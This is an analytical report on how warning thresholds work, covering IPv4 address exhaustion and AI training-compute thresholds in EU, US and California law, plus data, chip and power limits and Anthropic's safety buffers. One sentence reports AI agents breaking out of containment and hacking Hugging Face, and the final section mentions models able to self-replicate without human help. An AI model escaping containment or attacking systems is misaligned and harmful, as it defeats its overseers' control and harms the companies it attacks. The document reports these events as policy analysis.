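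The lasting remedy was IPv6, a new protocol with longer addresses. Engineers began studying the options around 1992 and standardised IPv6 later in the decade. Its addresses are 128 bits long, which allows far more addresses than there are devices. Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that nobody in the early 1990s could conceive of the transition taking more than five years.

*Google hits 50% IPv6* (Michaelson, 2026) reported that about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6 by April 2026, fifteen years after the central pool ran out. Adoption is uneven. In Brazil, it reached 60% of internet users in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. More than half of measured website hosts now offer IPv6, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of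 this to a handful of large hosting and cloud companies. Huston's projection puts the end of the transition in 2045, about fifty years after it began.

It would be hard to show that the triggers caused this transition. The global rule divided up the last blocks but did not require anyone to adopt IPv6. Scarcity presumably led some operators to switch, but they would have run short of new addresses with or without a rule about the last five blocks. Telecompaper attributes Brazil's transition to two decades of investment, policy and technical training, which began well before Latin America's pool ran out.

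Engineers saw the shortage coming in 1992, when about 35% of the usable addresses had gone, and they turned out to have almost nineteen years to prepare. But operators had little reason to use that time. An operator that adopted IPv6 early had to pay for new equipment and training, and still needed IPv4 to reach everyone who hadn't moved. Its customers noticed no difference. Huston wrote in a 2024 post, quoted in Slashdot's *IPv6 May Already Be Irrelevant*, that IPv6 "was just IP, with larger addresses". By contrast, an operator could share addresses on its own and benefit at once. In January 2026, Huston still saw no shared sense of urgency.

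Under the leeway formula, how early the trigger must be depends heavily on the response time. Between July 1990 and February 2011, the allocated total doubled about every nine years (2.3 doublings in 20.6 years). If the transition had taken the expected five years, a trigger at 68% of the usable addresses would have been early enough. For a fifty-year transition, the trigger would have had to be at about 2%, which is fewer than five blocks, and Postel had already assigned 43 by 1981. Operators took that long partly because rationing and sharing kept IPv4 working well enough for them to wait, not because the engineering required fifty years.

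## Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers based their triggers for AI on the size of a training run, mainly 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, because they had no finite pool to track, as IANA did with its remaining addresses. A company that trains a model using more compute than the threshold takes on legal duties, mostly to test the model and report on it.

### What the thresholds trigger

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission can also designate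 a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new law.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies training or planning to train a model with more compute than that had to tell the federal government about the run, its security and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

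California kept the 10²⁶ figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to National Law Review, anyone who has trained or started training a foundation model above this threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have further duties. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law lets them decide what the framework contains. The law also requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform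 later policy.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The American Enterprise Institute's overview, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

Congress has set no federal threshold. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill by Anthropic. It would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the text with a few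 congressional offices, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Sizes of model, not shares of a total

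These thresholds are absolute amounts of compute, counted separately for each model, rather than fractions of a total. A company could therefore train a hundred models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each without crossing the EU's threshold, even though together they would use more compute than the largest known training run.

A one-eighth tripwire for the American threshold of 10²⁶ would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is coincidentally close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But a Californian developer may exceed 10²⁶ if it publishes the required documents, so 10²⁶ isn't a limit. If 10²⁵ were itself an eighth of some limit, that limit would be 8 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, six times that amount, without exhausting any resource.

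### Checking the doubling time against the record

The arithmetic still gives an estimate of how long training compute takes to grow from one level to another. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the top five models has grown fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020. At that rate, three doublings take 15.5 months. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the first model over 10²⁶ FLOP should have followed the first over 10²⁵ by about 17 months.

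OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, came out in March 2023. The first model over 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 3, came out 23 months later, in February 2025. If compute rose tenfold in that time, from the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, it grew 3.3-fold a year and doubled every 6.9 months, so three doublings would take about 21 months. Two dates are weak evidence against a trend fitted to many models, especially as GPT-4 was already at twice the EU's threshold when it appeared. Still, if the trend were wrong by this much, the leeway would change by more than five months.

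The record since then is harder to interpret. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed, or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs. A regulator relying on a doubling time would need to know which explanation is correct.

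The two thresholds also gave very different amounts of warning. GPT-4 had crossed 10²⁵ nine months before European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, so the EU's line had no leeway at all. Biden's 10²⁶ was almost five times GPT-4's compute when the order came out, which is 2.25 doublings, or about a year at Epoch AI's rate. In fact nearly 16 months passed before Grok 3 appeared, and Trump had rescinded the order four weeks earlier. (Frontier training runs then lasted around 100 days, so much of Grok 3's training must have taken place while the order was still in force.)

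### How many models will cross 10²⁶?

As more models cross a fixed threshold, the regulator's workload grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how quickly the number of such models will rise. The researchers first project each year's largest training run from the investment in its hardware, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. They then spread the year's other models below that maximum, following the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few models came close to the largest and many used far less compute. They adjust the top of this distribution for the number of models they expect to exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, they draw as many models from it as they expect developers to release, and count those above the threshold.

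The cumulative number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP comes out as follows:

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many models they release and how many of those are near the frontier. Investment in the largest run levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion by 2030 in the aggressive one.

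The doubling formula fits these counts poorly. The median triples during 2026, which means it doubles in under eight months, but between 2028 and 2030 it takes about 15 months to double. The number of models depends on the whole distribution of training runs, which doesn't grow at the same rate as the largest run.

Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users, and only when they involve a new training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. California requires reports for substantially modified models as well as new ones, so the number of reports could be considerably higher than Epoch AI's count.

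Nobody outside the companies can say how many models have crossed 10²⁶, because the companies mostly keep their training compute secret. Grok 3 and Grok 4 have public estimates above that threshold, but two cases are far too few to test a median forecast of about 30 by January 2027. The best evidence on whether that forecast is too high comes from Anthropic.

### Frontier models below the threshold

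On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that some used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

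In 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted on Willison's blog. Later models may well have been bigger, but nearly two years on, most new Claude models were still under the threshold. If the same is true of other leading developers' models, Epoch AI's median count is too high. But McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its models may not be typical.

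Under SB 53, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue is large enough that it would then have to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so it wouldn't require one for a Claude model trained with less compute.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish argues that the law missed the incident because it relied on compute alone. Training compute may not be the whole explanation, because an incident must also be of a kind that the law classes as critical.

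### Algorithmic progress

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which a threshold in FLOP ignores. If methods improve by a factor a each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in:

time in months = 12 / log₁₀ a

This is the time it takes for a capability that once required a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to require only 10²⁵. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of model counts cites estimates of *a* from 1.8 to 5.3. These are well below Epoch's later best guess of 10 and the high of 60 in *The Closing Window*.

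| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the required compute to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1.8× | 47 months |
| 3× | 25 months |
| 5.3× | 17 months |
| 10× | 12 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

Biden's order is now a little over three years old. Even if training efficiency has improved only 1.8-fold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of October 2023 would now need about 1.6 × 10²⁵. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year, the same capability would need less than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the order's threshold.

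The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some test innovations one at a time and combine the gains, so the result depends on which innovations they include. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. According to the comment, one of those omitted, a training method called Muon, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. Researchers can't simply multiply Muon's gain by those of other methods, though, because two methods may fix the same inefficiency. Other researchers compare whole models of different ages, which captures everything that changed between them, including the training data. The comment compares models this way in three families to argue for a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag,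 a test of common-sense reasoning. The result also depends on scale, as with the Transformer.

### Later training, distillation and use

Efficiency is only one reason for the drift. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. More pre-training reliably made a model more capable. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind describes how this relationship has weakened.

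Much of the change comes from reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems step by step. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A law that adds up compute from both stages counts two very different kinds of FLOP as equal. It could also miss a dangerous improvement, since a model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could receive 10% more compute in reasoning training and still be under the threshold.

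Part of o1's gain came from letting it work longer on each question, which uses compute when the model runs, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. It also doesn't count gains from tools. OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it had tools, with no additional training, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a far more capable programmer by connecting it to outside software and databases.

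In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Regulators who count only the student's training run ignore most of the compute behind its abilities. The teacher may itself be over the threshold, but the developer can keep it in-house and sell the student.

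Accounting rules can fix some of this. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which Biden's order left out. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on such data, generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. But no rule yet covers the reward models that score answers during reasoning training, and according to the essay, nobody understands well how the different uses of compute combine to produce capability. Adding them all up would not necessarily give a better measure.

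Other measures can have the same limitation. AI companies have begun to publish pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike a count of FLOP, it reflects improvements in pre-training methods. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that includes reasoning training.

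### The case for a first filter

In a 2024 paper on training-compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as an initial filter. They argue that developers and regulators can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders can verify it, and that it correlates with capability well enough to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They recommend that regulators then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what developers must do, and update the threshold as technology changes.

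California's legislature had similar priorities. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews SB 53's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether others can verify the result. A capability test does badly on the first criterion because developers can't run it before they train the model.

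Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was more critical in a 2024 essay on the limits of compute thresholds. She called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. If lawmakers use compute at all, she proposes adjusting the threshold as the field changes, for example by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and combining it with other measures of risk.

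Hooker's recommendations are close to those of Heim and Koessler, who also want updates and additional measures. They differ more on whether the present thresholds are useful in the meantime. The reply to Hooker is that a threshold can be a useful filter without ranking models correctly, as long as it catches most of the dangerous ones. That was a fair defence of both thresholds in 2024, but it is much weaker for 10²⁶ now that Anthropic has trained frontier models below it. The EU is better protected because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models that fall under it.

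Hooker's percentile would keep the regulator's workload steady. Like the one-eighth principle, it sets the trigger at a fraction of a total, but that total is the number of models released in a year, which developers can increase at will. A model could also be in the bottom 90% by compute and still be unsafe.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because its more efficient training puts more of its models between the two thresholds. McCandlish considers that reasonable.

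David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models. He argued that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could easily absorb the cost (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October he had written that the draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

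An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 40% of that speed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, the same run would cost about $2 million in five years.

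Sacks's factor of one hundred is less persuasive. It measures the compute gap between a model at the threshold and the leading models, but McCandlish's disclosure shows that some models at the frontier of capability are much closer to the threshold. A revenue test, which SB 53 already uses, is a fairly simple remedy for the worry about small firms. With a limit of $500 million a year, a start-up with less revenue could train a model well above 10²⁵ without taking on the heaviest duties. The test would also exempt a dangerous model from those duties if its developer had little revenue, and Sacks could reasonably answer that successful start-ups would become subject to the rule as their revenue grew.

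### Raise the number or lower it?

Nearly everyone agrees that a fixed threshold needs updating, but the two main reasons for updating it call for opposite changes. Keeping the number of regulated models manageable would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow, and Epoch AI recommends either doing that or expanding regulators' capacity. Anthropic proposes lowering it as methods improve, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities. With methods improving threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and more models would exceed it each year.

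The doubling formula can't settle this, because it assumes a known, fixed limit. SB 53 instead relies on a yearly review. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the review mainly as protection against "scope creep", in which more and more models cross the threshold. That was a natural worry in 2025, before it became clear how capable a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could be.

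The Department of Technology took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. Its first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and any change to the compute threshold will then be up to the legislature. Broader rules may supersede the department's work. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing both during and after training (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

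## Text, chips and electricity: which inputs to AI can run out

A training run needs text, chips, electricity and time, and the one-eighth principle might apply directly to any of these that is a finite stock. Text written by people comes closest to being one. A legal threshold in FLOP is different, because nothing runs out when a developer crosses it.

### How much text there is

Language models learn mostly from public text, which developers count in tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 of an English word. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up all the high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

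The revised estimate starts from Google's index, which has about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. (The researchers' median, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.) Much of the web is useless for training, so they kept between 10% and 40% of the text. They then multiplied by three to five, because a model keeps learning from repeated text, though less each time.

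Even text is not strictly a finite stock, because training on a page doesn't use it up. The limit is on how much text any one model can learn from, so the relevant fraction is the largest training set divided by the stock, and past use doesn't need to be added up. Villalobos and colleagues think the stock grows by up to 10% a year as people write more. Publishers can also withdraw text. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 14,000 web domains in which the sources behind some training sets had restricted use of their data by as much as 45%.

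None of this matters much compared with the growth of training sets, which had been expanding 2.4-fold a year, or doubling every 9.5 months. The largest sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and the researchers forecast that a training set would match the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is strictly efficient, because the result is cheaper to run. Doing this moderately would bring the date forward to 2027, and doing it to an extreme would bring it forward to 2025.

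Between the two versions, the estimate of good text rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. That 30-fold increase equals 4.9 doublings. At 9.5 months per doubling, it adds just under four years, so the forecast moved only from 2024 to 2028.

### Passing one-eighth in 2025

An eighth of 300 trillion tokens is 37.5 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion, so on the trend the largest training set should have passed one-eighth about 13 months later. Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists its training data as about 40 trillion tokens. That total includes images and video, so text alone may have passed one-eighth later.

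Three doublings from April 2025 would take until about August 2027. However, the size of the stock is so uncertain that it is hard to say when training sets reach one-eighth of it. If the stock were 100 trillion tokens, Llama 3 would already have passed one-eighth. If it were 1,000 trillion, training sets on the same trend would not have reached one-eighth until the summer of 2026. The interval spans a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, which is more than the three doublings of warning that the trigger is supposed to provide.

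### What developers did instead

If the trend had continued, the largest training set would now have about 170 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), notes that the leading companies have stopped publishing the sizes of their datasets, so outsiders don't know whether any is that large. Developers who do publish them report sizes well below Scout's. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, and the largest model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) on 17 trillion. Neither is a frontier model, so these figures are weak evidence of how much data the biggest companies use.

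Developers can stretch their text by repeating it. Experiments cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that repeating text and adding computer code could make up for a 75% cut in the text supply. That gives developers two more doublings, or 19 months, though the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the repetition. Developers can also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. In a simple model of the trade-off, compute can grow up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off.

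Synthetic data, which AI models write, could add far more. Arcee's data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of it, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. Rephrasing may make the text easier to learn from, but it still relies on what people wrote. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small model, with 600 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), that learned only from synthetic data and could answer questions straight after pre-training. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then it trailed by more than ten points.

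Stanford HAI is not convinced that such results carry over to large general models. It finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pre-training, although mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster. It does report good results from better data selection. OLMo 3.1 Think's developers pruned and filtered its training text with unusual care, and the model matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

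Reinforcement learning needs no new human writing where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Other things improved over the same period, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, but a shortage of text hasn't stopped progress.

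Some sources of text remain mostly unused. Private messages and closed social platforms might bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but training on them would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Meta has taken a more limited step by training on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with its assistant. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

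The forecast window of 2026 to 2032, which Stanford HAI still quotes, has begun, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Some leading researchers say the good text has already run out. The paper's other prediction, that developers would probably find ways around the shortage, has done better. "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies," Villalobos said in an interview that Fortune quoted in January 2025.

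A trigger at one-eighth of the available text would have added little. OpenAI released its first reasoning models seven months before Llama 4 Scout, the first model to reach that level, so the search for substitutes was already well under way. A company that finds a substitute for text benefits immediately, whereas a network operator that adopted IPv6 early paid for a transition that helped it only if others followed.

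### Chips and the money to buy them

Compute is a flow, so training a model doesn't use up the chips, though they eventually wear out. They last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the total. Retiring old chips therefore hardly affects the total. The world's computing capacity would shrink only if sales fell below the rate at which old chips wear out.

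The other physical inputs also grow, at different speeds:

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Chip factories and money |
| Installed computing capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Chip sales and installation |
| Installed computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 8.7 months | Chip sales and installation |
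| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, 2023–2025 | 3× | 7.6 months | Grid connections and building time |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | 25 months | Better methods and chips arriving during the run |

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 covers the chips of all the major designers. Its more recent figure of 2.6, from *Data Insights*, is already close to the growth rate of sales. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

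One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a disruption there could halt most of the growth in AI compute. Even without a disruption, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Money may become scarce as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in June 2026 the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations within months. To keep expanding at that pace, they would then have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings.

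All of these constraints limit how fast capacity grows. None sets a total that use would exhaust, unless a government decides to impose one.

### Electricity

Running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates this by adding up the chips' rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Three more doublings would bring the total to 240 gigawatts, almost eight times New York's peak.

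Electricity is also a flow. Some power stations burn a finite fuel, but a data centre's consumption today doesn't reduce the grid's capacity tomorrow. The difficulty is expanding that capacity quickly enough. Transmission lines take years to plan and build, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. In slightly less time, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, more than three doublings.

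More efficient chips ease the limit on electricity somewhat. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of those years, but its computing capacity quadrupled, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

### The length of a training run

Training time can't be stored or used up, but there is a point beyond which a longer run makes a worse model. A developer who starts now is committed to today's methods and chips, and a rival who waits gets better ones. Suppose that a model has to be ready by a fixed date, that its training lasts L years, and that methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g. The result of the training is then proportional to:

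L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time available, and the second is the penalty for starting with older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, then g is ln 4.05, or about 1.40 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months.

That matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months. The length of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, so they should reach the limit around May 2027. An eighth of 8.6 months is about a month. On the same trend, frontier runs passed that length in early 2021, six years before the limit.

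The limit depends on the pace of progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's later best guess, the best length is only 4.6 months. The leading models already train for more than 100 days, so their developers may be much closer to the limit than the 2027 date suggests. (The formula also assumes that a developer can't upgrade during a run. In practice, developers can add new chips part of the way through.)

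When training runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

### Shares of the world's compute

There is one fraction of compute that does have a fixed maximum. No training run and no company can use more than 100% of the world's AI chips, however many there are. If the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor a each year and the world's capacity by a factor b, the run's share grows by a/b. Therefore:

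doubling time of the share in years = 1 / log₂(a/b)

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, close to its average since 2022, training's share of it grows by a factor of 5/3.4, or about 1.47, each year. The share then doubles every 1.8 years, so three doublings take 5.4 years, about four times as long as three doublings of training compute itself.

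The answer is very sensitive to both rates:

| Growth of the user's compute | Growth of world capacity | Share doubles in | Three doublings last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4× | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 5× | 2.6× | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 3.3× | 2.6× | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| 3.3× | 3.3× | Never | No limit |

The release dates of GPT-4 and Grok 3 imply that the compute used in the largest training run grew about 3.3-fold a year. If that is right, the largest run's share of capacity might not have grown at all while capacity was also growing 3.3-fold a year. The largest single data centre has also grown at about the same pace as capacity's average. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

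The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 0.4% of what the world's AI chips could have performed in 2025. Those chips averaged perhaps 10 million H100-equivalents during the year. If each could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of full speed, together they could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations. The largest run's share would have to double five times to reach one-eighth. At the rates in the first two rows of the table, that would happen between 2030 and 2034.

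In practice, a training run would first be limited by how much compute its developer could devote to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute was 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. For a single run to take one-eighth of the world's yearly total, OpenAI would have had to devote roughly its entire fleet to it for a year. But OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs.

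The leading AI companies together use well over one-eighth of the world's operating AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. These add up to 6.1 million. If chips take three months to install after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide, and the five companies' share was 38%. If installation takes six months, the total was about 12 million and their share was 51%.

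A 38% share is 1.4 doublings short of 100%. If the five companies quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while world capacity tripled each year, they would reach 100% in the spring of 2029. If world capacity grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would get there about a year earlier.

These dates are too early, because a share becomes harder to increase as it approaches the whole. Other firms have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts. Some companies also grow by renting capacity from others in the group, which leaves the combined share unchanged. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Chip ownership gives some idea of the slowdown. According to Epoch AI, five large cloud and internet companies held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. At that pace a share would take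 about ten years to double, and a share already above half cannot double.

### Reaching 100%

If the five companies took every AI chip in the world, their compute could then grow only as fast as the world total. If that slowed their growth from fourfold a year to 2.6-fold, their doubling time would rise from 6 months to 8.7 months. They would still have more chips the following year.

Epoch AI expects no "wall" at that point. Companies could go on training new models with the chips they had, and even constant spending would keep adding to the total for years. Continuing to quadruple would be much harder. Spending on AI chips and data centres may be about $1 trillion in 2027, and it would then have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

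Companies that use all the world's AI chips this year leave them available next year, so the harm that Elvis and Milligan worry about doesn't arise. But leading companies that take a high share of the chips can still harm smaller AI developers, biologists and roboticists, who need the same ones. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for language model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so the shortage may get worse. A limit on the leading companies' share could protect other users, much as competition law does.

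An alarm tied to the five companies' share of world compute would be a poor guide to how powerful AI was becoming, though. If their share stayed at 38% while world capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, their combined compute would rise from 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 41 million two years later without setting off the alarm.

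## Safety buffers in AI companies' own policies

Some AI companies have instead set warnings according to what their models can do. Anthropic published the first such scheme, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy aimed to set each warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. This is close to Elvis and Milligan's one-eighth, since it leaves 2.6 doublings before the danger point instead of three.

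### How the 6× buffer worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic committed to tightening security before training a level 3 model, to pausing if it wasn't ready, and to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

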